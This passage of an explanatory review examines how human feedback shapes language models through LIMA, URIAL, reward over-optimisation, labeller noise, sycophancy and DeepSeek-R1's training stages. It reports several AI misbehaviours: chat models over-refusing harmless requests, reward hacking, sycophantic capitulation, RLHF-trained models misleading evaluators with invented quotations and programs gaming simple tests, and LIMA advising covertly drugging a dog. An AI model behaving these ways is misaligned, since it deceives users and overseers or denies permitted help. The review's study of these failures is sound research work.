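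LIMA's safety was harder to fix. The model gave a safe response to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worst when the intent was implicit. When a user wanted to slip something into a barking dog's food without the neighbours noticing, LIMA recommended a drug and explained how to give it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could more easily draw a weak response from LIMA than from a commercial product.

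LIMA had no reward model, but human preferences still shaped it because people had judged its training responses before training began. The Stack Exchange answers in its training set were the top answers to highly rated questions, and each had a score of at least 10 from the site's users. The researchers also picked stories from Reddit's most upvoted posts, wrote 200 of the responses themselves, and chose by hand which version of the trained model to keep.

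### A prompt in place of training

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, went further and left the base model unchanged. They first measured how much post-training changes a model's choice of words. They had the chat version of Meta's Llama 2 respond to 1,000 prompts, then gave the base model the same text up to each token and checked how it ranked the token the chat model had chosen. The base model ranked that token first 78% of the time and in its top three 92% of the time. The tokens that differed most mostly concerned style or safety, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry".

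This fits the idea that the knowledge comes from pretraining, but the percentages understate the effect of post-training because, at every position, the base model was continuing a response that the chat model had already begun. A single early word can decide whether the rest is an answer or a refusal, and the base model will often continue in the same way after that word. Lin and colleagues found that the two models differed most near the start of a response.

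"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" tests whether a prompt can make a base model behave like a tuned chat model. The prompt, URIAL, consists of general instructions and three example exchanges, about 1,000 tokens in all. GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored safety on a separate set of prompts.

| Llama 2 model | Helpfulness | Safety | Average of all six scores |
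|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base, bare template | 3.05 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| 7B base, URIAL prompt | 4.22 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| 7B chat (RLHF) | 4.10 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| 70B base, bare template | 3.70 | 1.50 | 3.33 |
| 70B base, URIAL prompt | 4.72 | 4.96 | 4.74 |
| 70B chat (RLHF) | 4.50 | 5.00 | 4.67 |

At 70 billion parameters, the prompted base model scored slightly higher than the chat model. At 7 billion, the chat model scored higher, with safety accounting for about nine-tenths of its lead. The prompted model was more helpful even at 7 billion, partly because Meta's chat models refused too many requests. For example, the 70-billion-parameter chat model declined to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, on the grounds that murder mysteries may cause harm.

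People who checked 100 of the examples preferred the prompted 70-billion-parameter model in 16.5% of cases and the chat model in 8.4%, and called the rest ties. This is better evidence that the two were about equally good on ordinary requests than that prompting is superior. Lin and colleagues thought that training might still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents.

The prompt also reflected human feedback. The researchers had noticed that ChatGPT and similar models often answered in lists, presumably because their reward models gave lists higher scores, and they wrote their three examples in the same style. The base model was therefore copying a style that other models had probably acquired through RLHF. Someone had to discover that style first, and a prompt written in 2020 might not have used it.

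### Why ranking samples differs from imitating examples

Suppose 60% of the demonstrations for a prompt are good and 40% are sloppy. A model that imitates them perfectly will give a good response 60% of the time. Now suppose people compare this model's responses and pick a good one over a sloppy one nine times out of ten. Under Bradley–Terry, the gap in reward between the two is log 9, or about 2.2. At β = 1, reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of a good response by nine, which raises the share of good responses from 60% to 93%.

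A model that began by copying Reddit users could end up writing summaries that people preferred to the users' own, because it only had to produce good summaries some of the time for labellers to pick them out. Discarding the sloppy demonstrations before training would bring a similar benefit, and LIMA's careful selection of examples did much the same thing.

Comparisons also address mistakes that demonstrations never contain. During imitation, the model predicts the next token of text that a person wrote. When it generates a response, it has to continue its own text, and one odd sentence can put it in a context that no demonstration covered. Stiennon and colleagues gave this mismatch as one reason imitation falls short. When people rank the model's own samples, those samples include its actual mistakes, and training can make them less likely. But if every sample is poor, ranking only identifies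 the least bad one, as with Anthropic's refusals.

These differences should affect how a model handles unfamiliar prompts and how varied its responses are. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) tested both by comparing SFT, RLHF and best-of-N sampling, which draws several responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. RLHF generalised better than SFT to inputs unlike the training data, but its outputs were less diverse. Earlier studies had found some evidence that RLHF generalises well. For example, Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter model, trained only on Reddit, summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries.

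Later work has qualified both findings. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on two decision-making tasks when the training data included varied prompts and worked reasoning. This is limited evidence, but it suggests that some of SFT's apparent weakness came from narrow data.

Preference training reduces the diversity of a model's responses, but SFT can too. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measured the variety of wording among responses to the same prompt after each stage of training. For one instruction-following model, the score on Reddit summaries fell gradually, from 0.95 in the base model to 0.90 after SFT, 0.86 after DPO and 0.84 after the final stage. On news summaries, the largest drop came with DPO, from 0.99 to 0.77. In creative writing, the score fell from 1.16 to 1.02 after SFT and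 stayed there through the later stages. Dropping preference training might therefore do very little to make stories more varied.

### Where coherence and helpfulness come from

Most of a chat model's coherence comes from pretraining. With three examples in its prompt, the base version of Llama 2 70B scored 4.95 out of 5 for clarity, slightly higher than the chat version. But a base model does not reliably answer the request and then stop.

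Demonstrations teach a model that tendency, along with how to format an answer and stay on topic over several turns. The model does not need many demonstrations if they are good, and a prompt can sometimes replace them. None of these studies supports the claim that a model needs RLHF to be coherent.

Preferences contribute more to helpfulness. They affect which details a response includes, how closely it follows the user's constraints, and when it refuses, sometimes for the worse. InstructGPT's 73% win rate over its own SFT model is the best single measure of this contribution, but it probably overstates what ranking adds by itself, because the SFT model was trained on less human data. The contribution may also shrink as base models and demonstrations improve. However, the two studies that had no preference stage relied on examples that people had voted for, or on a style borrowed from models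 trained with human feedback, so they are good evidence that a developer can skip the reward model but much weaker evidence that human preferences are unnecessary.

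## Experiments on where human feedback misleads

A preference reward can go wrong because the reward model predicts people's choices badly, or because people chose the worse response. More comparisons improve the predictions, but if people often approve wrong answers, a more accurate reward model reproduces that mistake more closely.

### How far labellers agree

Labellers agree best about things they can see at a glance. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had crowdworkers mark errors in summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and collected five sets of marks for 200 pairs of responses. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the crowdworkers scored 0.94 on whether a response refused the request but 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback*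 (2022) used a different scale, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but its labellers also had trouble agreeing about factual errors, even after passing a qualification test. They scored 0.56 on whether a summary added information missing from the source, and only 0.19 on whether it distorted what the source said.

Overall preferences are noisy too. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 participants agreed with the existing labels in a public Anthropic dataset 56.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers had agreed with each other about 63% of the time. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, cite an accuracy of about 72% for a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. A model can match the labels more often than labellers match each other. If 75% of labellers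 prefer response A, two labellers picked at random will agree 62.5% of the time, while a model that always predicts A will be right 75% of the time. An accuracy in the low seventies may therefore be close to the best any reward model can do on those labels.

Wu also tested how firmly people hold their preferences. Participants picked the better of two responses and then explained their choice on a new page. In a fifth of the trials, that page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star, but then praised the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate. The result suggests that many of the choices a reward model learns from reflect only a slight preference. The 91% of swaps that went unnoticed is not an error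 rate for labels, because ordinary data collection doesn't involve swapping responses.

Wu reversed a random share of the preference labels and trained reward models on the result to see how much damage bad labels do. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses for a model with 86 million parameters, and it took 33% to do the same for a model with 2 billion. But reversing 10% lowered accuracy, the usual check on a reward model, by less than one percentage point. When Wu reversed half the labels, which leaves no information about preference, the response the reward model scored highest out of 64 was no better than one picked at random. The chosen response's score still rose as the model had more responses to choose from, and longer responses tended to score higher.

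The damage also depended on which labels were wrong. Reversing 30% of the labels nearly destroyed the signal when Wu chose the closest pairs, but left it largely intact when the pairs had a clear winner. Random slips are therefore fairly easy to repair with a larger reward model or several labels per pair. Confusion concentrated on close pairs is more harmful, and an extra label is least likely to resolve it.

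### How long a policy can train against an imperfect reward

Even a fairly accurate reward model becomes unreliable if a policy trains against it for long enough. Stiennon and colleagues had seen this with summaries, but measuring the effect in detail would have taken a huge number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels, and optimised a policy against each proxy. They then used the gold model to check whether the policies' responses were really improving.

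Both scores rose at first. After a while the proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score's gain as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point:

Best-of-N sampling: gain = d × (a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

Roughly, a measures how quickly the responses improve at first, and b measures how strongly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement as the policy moves away from its starting point. The turning point, where the slope is zero, is at d = a/(2b) for best-of-N and d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using at most 1,000 samples per prompt, and it predicted the results well for up to 60,000.

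With a larger proxy, the gold score peaks at a higher KL divergence. In the reinforcement learning runs, a hardly changed with the proxy's size, while b fell steadily as the proxy grew. Because b appears in an exponent in the formula for the peak, a modest drop in b can move the peak much further out and raise it. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of about 7.4. If b falls to 0.4, the peak comes at about 20 and is 32% higher.

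More data also helped, though the pattern was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved results substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times didn't help. A larger policy gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues' result for the KL penalty was less encouraging. At a given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked only as a form of early stopping. They warned that this could depend on their training settings. Stopping early avoids the decline in the gold score, but a developer can't tell from the proxy's score when that decline has begun.

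Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer a rule for this. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with up to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of whichever was smaller, the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A developer should therefore let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which means that ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. More labels always help, but they soon become an expensive way to improve a reward. In the simplest version of their formula, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by about 11%.

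Dropping the reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO-style methods and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also described them well, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The over-optimisation evidently comes from learning preferences from limited data, with or without a separate reward model.

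Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes should work better than using a fixed set. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same distance into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add b × d × log k to the gain if a and b stayed constant. They did not test this, but it fits Anthropic's experience with weekly retraining. But in all these experiments, the gold labels are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues noted that their set-up leaves out cases where labellers pick a response that only appears to be what they want.

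### Long answers and confident wording

Labellers often rely on qualities that are easier to see than accuracy. In Hosking and colleagues' study, ratings rose with the length of a response until repetition became a problem. The preference may be reasonable up to that point, since a longer answer can contain more of what the user needs. But training can push a policy well past it. Gao and colleagues reported that their optimised policies sometimes wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

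Developers can penalise length during training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a correction of this kind changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but did not cure over-optimisation, and may have made it worse, perhaps because a policy that can no longer gain from length exploits some other flaw. The study's smaller models relied more on length, which suggests that a more capable model would be less prone to this error.

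Confident wording is a more serious problem because it hides mistakes. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models answer in a cautious or an authoritative style. Crowdworkers, who were told to use Wikipedia or Google, then checked the responses for factual errors. The researchers carefully checked 300 of the responses themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

| Style of response | Factual errors found by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
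|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in authoritative responses, where the researchers found the most. The error rates are rough, because the researchers checked only about 60 responses in each style and knew what they were looking for. But the two groups' rates differed by 22 percentage points for authoritative responses and 5 for cautious ones, which is hard to attribute to chance alone.

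More assertive responses also received higher overall quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. Good answers may sound more confident, so this doesn't show that assertiveness caused the higher ratings. Llama 2 13B Chat, an RLHF model, sounded more assertive than other models whose responses people rated equally good. Hosking and colleagues called this preliminary evidence, since the models differed in many other ways.

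*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF, which is a better test. After training, more than 80% of its responses received the evaluator's top rating, an increase of 48%. On the Marketplace benchmark, the same training increased empty rhetoric, vague "weasel" wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements).

Asking better questions helps to some extent. When Hosking and colleagues had people check a response for specific errors before rating it, the overall ratings tracked those errors more closely. However, first impressions also affected the checks. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in a response when it was paired with the wrong prompt, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false. Hosking and colleagues suggested precise instructions, several examples and trained labellers. All three should improve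 the data as long as someone with enough time could find the error.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give users the answer they seem to want at the expense of accuracy. Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants released by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for it. After an assistant answered a question, the researchers replied that they didn't think the answer was right and asked if the assistant was sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer before the assistant had answered, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

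Sharma and colleagues tested whether human preferences encourage sycophancy, using 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic. A statistical model based on these features predicted 71% of people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors, although truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

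No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. But even a weak preference can have a large effect after training. Winning 56% of comparisons corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24, which at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the agreeable response by about 11, other things being equal.

Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. They compared responses that corrected the user with a persuasive response that agreed, chosen from 4,096 samples. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeable response above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeable response, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable response still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who could not look anything up also preferred the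 explained corrections overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so the agreeable responses weren't flattering them. Presumably they often couldn't tell which response was true.

Training had mixed effects on sycophancy. Sycophantic feedback and the repetition of users' mistakes both increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but both were already present when it began. In a separate test, using the same reward model to pick the best of several responses reduced some kinds of sycophancy. The selected responses were less sycophantic when a request for truthful answers was added to the conversation that the reward model scored, which shows that the model contained information about truthfulness that its ordinary scores did not fully use. For the hardest misconceptions, when the ordinary reward model selected from 4,096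 deliberately sycophantic samples, about 75% of the chosen responses were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for a judge that always preferred the truth.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families, taken at different stages of training. Base models largely did not give up a stated answer when the user objected, but every post-trained version showed this behavior. When the user suggested a different answer, most post-trained models gave up answers they had been confident in as often as ones they had been less sure of. Some of the post-trained versions had not yet gone through preference training, so human comparisons are probably not the only cause. Training on demonstrations of a polite assistant may also teach a model to back down.

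Replacing labellers with language models doesn't remove the problem, because language models can be sycophantic too. Wu asked models to compare two responses, then put explicit social pressure on them to change their verdicts. The median rate of giving in was 91.4% across 13 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are no longer the latest. An automatic judge in a training run doesn't normally face an insistent user, so the result is more relevant to how models behave in conversation than to how they grade.

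Developers have made progress on sycophancy since OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70 to 85% lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and encouragement of user delusion. It is harder to say how much of the problem remains. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) found five ways of measuring sycophancy in the literature, but no studies of whether people perceive the measured behaviour as sycophantic.

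### Judging what one cannot check

Better labels can correct a preference for long or agreeable answers only if someone can recognise the better response. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied evaluators who were short of time. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. In each task, evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions from models before and after RLHF, without knowing which model had produced them.

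Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one based on general chat preferences and the other on human judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. They chose this reward because they had noticed that evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests.

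| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After training, the models' answers were hardly more often correct, but people approved them more often. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. The question-answering model had learned to support wrong answers with more convincing invented quotations and statistics. The programs had become harder to read and better at passing simple tests. One program passed all four tests that an evaluator wrote, which left the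 evaluator fully confident in it, but it passed only 27% of the benchmark's own tests. The programming reward came from a program, so this half of the study shows the danger of weak verifiers at least as much as that of human feedback.

The question-answering result has a serious flaw. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the code cut the passages so short during training that about 87% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passage. Most of the time, therefore, the policy had no way to find the right answer, and neither reward model could check whether it had, though both could still reward an argument that sounded good.

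Chandna and colleagues repeated the training against the general reward model with the full passages, a newer base model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passages accounted for most of the gain. They did not repeat the human evaluation or test the task-specific reward model. In the programming task, they found that the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not rerun the training.

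Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as realistic, since people with little time can't check a long text either. This is true of some labelling work, but they did not mention the cuts in their paper and presented the training as standard RLHF. Together, the two studies support the narrower conclusion that a preference reward can teach a model to be right when the judge has the evidence, but can teach it to persuade when neither the judge nor the policy has it. Giving the judge the source text, more time or a reference answer is therefore a remedy where those things are available.

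For harder work, the usual proposal is to have another model help the evaluator by writing critiques or test cases. Wen and colleagues pointed out that most studies of such help had not tested it on the subtle, misleading errors that matter here. They tested a different safeguard, a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It did little better than guessing on their own RLHF-trained model, although a similar detector had been nearly perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model trained to write them deliberately.

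They also trained both models on the correct reward, which for programming meant passing every test in the benchmark. Correctness improved, and the rate at which people approved wrong answers rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. Evaluators became more confident and better calibrated on the programs. On the reading questions, they often chose "unsure", because the reward had covered only the choice of answer and the arguments were still unconvincing.

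## A model trained without human feedback, compared stage by stage

In January 2025 DeepSeek released two reasoning models built from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by pure RL, and added demonstrations and preference rewards to make DeepSeek-R1. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper reports benchmark scores for both models and for three checkpoints between them, so we can see roughly where the ability to chat came from. Nature published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), that September. Its supplement describes the training data and the human work in more detail.

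### Rewarding only correct answers

V3-Base has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek gave it a short template describing a conversation in which an assistant reasons and then answers, with tags around each part. The reward gave equal weight to accuracy, which a verifier checked, and to format, which required the model to keep its reasoning inside the tags. DeepSeek didn't use a reward model because it had found that reward models are prone to reward hacking in large training runs and take a lot of compute to retrain.

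The questions covered mathematics, programming, science and logic. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because they had no reliable way to mark them.

Each training step used 32 questions. The model wrote 16 responses to each, and GRPO scored them against one another. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A majority vote over repeated attempts raised it to 86.7%. The average human competitor scores about 38%. Responses grew much longer, and words associated with checking, such as "wait" and "mistake", became five to seven times as common.

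Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for Nature, warned against reading too much into those words. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, he pointed out that the reward credits every token of a correct response, including dead ends, so the model can't learn from it which steps were useful. He also noted that the method needs a base model that already guesses right some of the time. DeepSeek's own early trials support this second point. Pure RL on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and their responses became repetitive as they grew longer.

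R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, the main languages of the base model's training text. Its response to the user often contained only the final answer. The model was also weak at writing and at open-ended questions. DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the KL penalty could do little to preserve the base model's style.

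R1-Zero even followed instructions less well than V3-Base, the model it started from, scoring 46.6% on IFEval against 58.6%. IFEval uses a program to check explicit instructions, such as a request for a summary of fewer than four sentences. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning did not include such instructions, but a verifier could have rewarded the model for following them, so this fault is not an argument for human feedback.

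### From R1-Zero to R1

To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on thousands of R1-Zero's solutions, rewritten to be more readable. DeepSeek then trained the resulting checkpoint, Dev1, with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, using verifiable rewards and an extra reward for keeping to one language. This produced Dev2.

The researchers then sampled solutions from the model and kept about 600,000 that were correct and readable. They added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and other general tasks. They fine-tuned V3-Base again on all of it to produce Dev3. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to produce R1, with verifiable rewards for reasoning and reward models for general requests.

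In the table, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard cover open-ended requests, and their scores reflect how often a judging model picks the response over a reference response. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and CNMO 2024 is a Chinese high-school mathematics olympiad. The last row shows DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier chat model, built from the same base model.

| Model | Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | IFEval | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | CNMO 2024 |
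|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Pure RL | 24.7 | 53.6 | 46.6 | 77.9 | 75.8 | 88.1 |
| Dev1 | SFT on thousands of rewritten solutions | 50.1 | 77.0 | 71.7 | 59.0 | 66.1 | 58.0 |
| Dev2 | Dev1 plus RL on reasoning | 55.8 | 73.2 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 70.7 | 73.9 |
| Dev3 | SFT on 800,000 examples | 62.1 | 75.6 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 71.2 | 77.3 |
| R1 | Dev3 plus RL with both kinds of reward | 87.6 | 92.3 | 83.3 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 78.8 |
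| V3 | Conventional SFT and RL | 70.0 | 85.5 | 86.1 | 39.2 | 59.1 | 43.2 |

V3 scored far higher than R1-Zero on all three tests of chat and instruction-following, but far lower on all three tests of reasoning.

A few thousand demonstrations closed much of the gap between R1-Zero and R1 in instruction following. Dev1 scored twice as high as R1-Zero on AlpacaEval, and its 25-point lead over R1-Zero on IFEval is about two-thirds of R1's lead. This fits the LIMA result that a small set of good examples can teach a model to act as an assistant. Dev1 was much worse than R1-Zero at mathematics, which DeepSeek attributes to the small size of the dataset. Dev1 had also not yet had any reinforcement learning of its own.

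Training on verifiable rewards then restored most of the lost reasoning performance, adding 15 points on AIME and 16 on CNMO. It did little for chat, where AlpacaEval rose by 6 points, Arena-Hard fell by 4 and IFEval hardly moved. This is the most informative step in the table about RLVR, because the model could already behave as an assistant when the stage began, and further training on mathematics and code made it only slightly better at that, if at all.

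Training on the 800,000 examples improved chat scores moderately and code editing substantially, with the score on the Aider-Polyglot benchmark rising from 25.6 to 44.8. DeepSeek attributes these gains to the general and software-engineering examples. The final stage then raised the AlpacaEval score by 25.5 points and the Arena-Hard score by 16.7, while most reasoning scores changed little.

R1-Zero stayed ahead of R1 by 4 points on GPQA and 9 on CNMO. R1 did better on AIME and much better in competitive programming, with a Codeforces rating of 2029 against 1444, so making the model readable does not seem to have damaged its reasoning in general. R1-Zero may have kept its lead on GPQA and CNMO partly because it had far more reinforcement learning. Its training took about 101,000 GPU hours, compared with 41,000 for R1.

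### A preference written as a rule

To reduce language mixing, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. If a question is in English and 950 of the 1,000 words of reasoning are English, the reward is 0.95.

To measure how this reward affected performance, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. The reward kept language consistency stable, with about the same mathematics scores and slightly lower coding scores. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer text they can read. The experiment used a small model that had learned from R1's outputs, so the effect on R1 itself could have been different.

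This reward reflects a human preference, but DeepSeek could apply it without comparisons or a reward model because someone had noticed what readers disliked and found a way to count it. It worked only partly, since R1 may still reason and answer in English when the user writes in a language other than English or Chinese.

### Why preference rewards ran for only 400 steps

The final stage lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400. It found that training for longer against the helpfulness reward model could lead to reward hacking.

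The Nature supplement illustrates this with a plot covering about 700 steps. The reward model's score climbs while the model's success rate on Codeforces problems falls. The scale for that success rate runs only from 28% to 36%, so the decline was a few percentage points.

The plot is weaker evidence of reward hacking than the gold-model experiments of Gao and colleagues, who measured the same quality that their proxy was supposed to predict. DeepSeek compared a helpfulness score with a programming score, so the responses might have become more helpful to ordinary users while the model got worse at code. That would be closer to the alignment tax that Ouyang and colleagues found in InstructGPT. Either way, DeepSeek had a practical reason to stop early, which it could see from a verifiable benchmark but not from the reward model's score.

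The table has no scores from step 1,300, just before the preference rewards were introduced, so it is uncertain how much the 400 steps contributed. They probably account for most of the jump in chat scores, because the earlier stage that relied on verifiable rewards had barely changed those scores, and nothing suggests that another 1,300 steps of similar training would have added 25 points on AlpacaEval.

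The final stage also included a safety reward, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe. On DeepSeek's own set of 1,120 risky questions, R1 still gave unsafe responses 25.2% of the time without an external filter, compared with 17.6% for V3. With jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get around a model's safety training, the rates rose to 85.9% for R1 and 36.4% for V3.

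### Where people came in

Most of the human work the supplement describes went into demonstrations. R1-Zero produced several solutions to each of thousands of problems, and automatic filters kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Annotators rewrote some solutions in a more natural, conversational style. A language model used these as examples to rewrite many more, and people checked the results. DeepSeek-V3 translated passages that were in other languages into the language of the question and wrote the explanations R1-Zero had left out.

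DeepSeek says it favoured "I" in R1's reasoning mainly for product reasons, because users tend to find first-person reasoning more engaging. R1-Zero had written "we" or avoided pronouns. The researchers acknowledged that the new style might lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that the lively reasoning mostly reflected their own design. Human taste therefore shaped R1 well before any preference reward did, and it created a risk of misplaced trust similar to that of confident wording in RLHF.

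For the general examples, DeepSeek reused part of V3's fine-tuning data. It had V3 write out reasoning for some of them, and annotators checked the outputs for accuracy.

V3, not people, judged the 66,000 helpfulness pairs. Its written instructions were to draft its own answer first, then consider whether each response was helpful, relevant and concise. R1 is therefore a good example of preference training without new human comparisons, though human preferences still shaped the training.

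There is some evidence that people liked the result. A week after its release, R1 tied for first place with OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini-Exp-1206 on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous responses and vote for one, in a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting. Users voted only on the finished model, so the ranking can't show which training stage they were responding to.

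### What the stages cannot separate

Every stage after R1-Zero changed more than one thing. Dev1 differed from R1-Zero in both training method and data. The final stage added general prompts, a helpfulness reward and a safety reward at once. R1-Zero's training prompts included no requests for advice or stories, so its low chat scores could be due to the lack of such prompts as much as to the lack of a preference reward.

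A model, GPT-4 Turbo, also compared the responses for both chat benchmarks. It received only the final part of each response, without the reasoning, to reduce the advantage of long text. This probably lowered R1-Zero's scores, because its final part could be a bare answer. Some of the improvement from R1-Zero to Dev1 may therefore come from including an explanation in the final part. That helps users, but it is a narrower improvement than better judgement about what to write.

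V3 judged the 66,000 pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format, so R1 trained against a reward based on much the same instructions that Arena-Hard's judge later followed. This could have inflated the last jump on Arena-Hard. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because R1 gained even more on AlpacaEval, which has its own protocol.

Finally, V3-Base had probably absorbed some human feedback during pretraining. DeepSeek used ordinary web pages and e-books, but found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero could therefore have picked up habits from chatbots that had been through RLHF. If so, even its low chat scores are higher than pure RL would achieve with a model pretrained only on text written by people.

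The same issue raised doubts about R1-Zero's reasoning, but the evidence there is reassuring. DeepSeek told the paper's reviewers that R1 had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, one of the reviewers, said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that he couldn't be completely sure, but that other laboratories' replications suggested the recipe worked without such examples. DeepSeek also applied pure RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, a model released a month before o1, when there were no o1-style reasoning traces on the web. The trained model solved 22.3% of AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version.

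DeepSeek's researchers did not present R1-Zero as a substitute for the full recipe. They expected pure RL to surpass people on any task that a verifier can evaluate effectively, however hard it is for humans. For tasks such as writing, they thought that a policy would learn to exploit a reward assigned by a model, and they called scaling up pure RL there "an open challenge". In R1, they therefore had people help create demonstrations for such tasks and limited RL on those tasks to a few hundred steps. They concluded that SFT and RL were both "indispensable". Their objection is that the reward is unreliable, so it would no longer apply if someone built a reliable reward for writing, with or without human labels.

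### Later runs from base models

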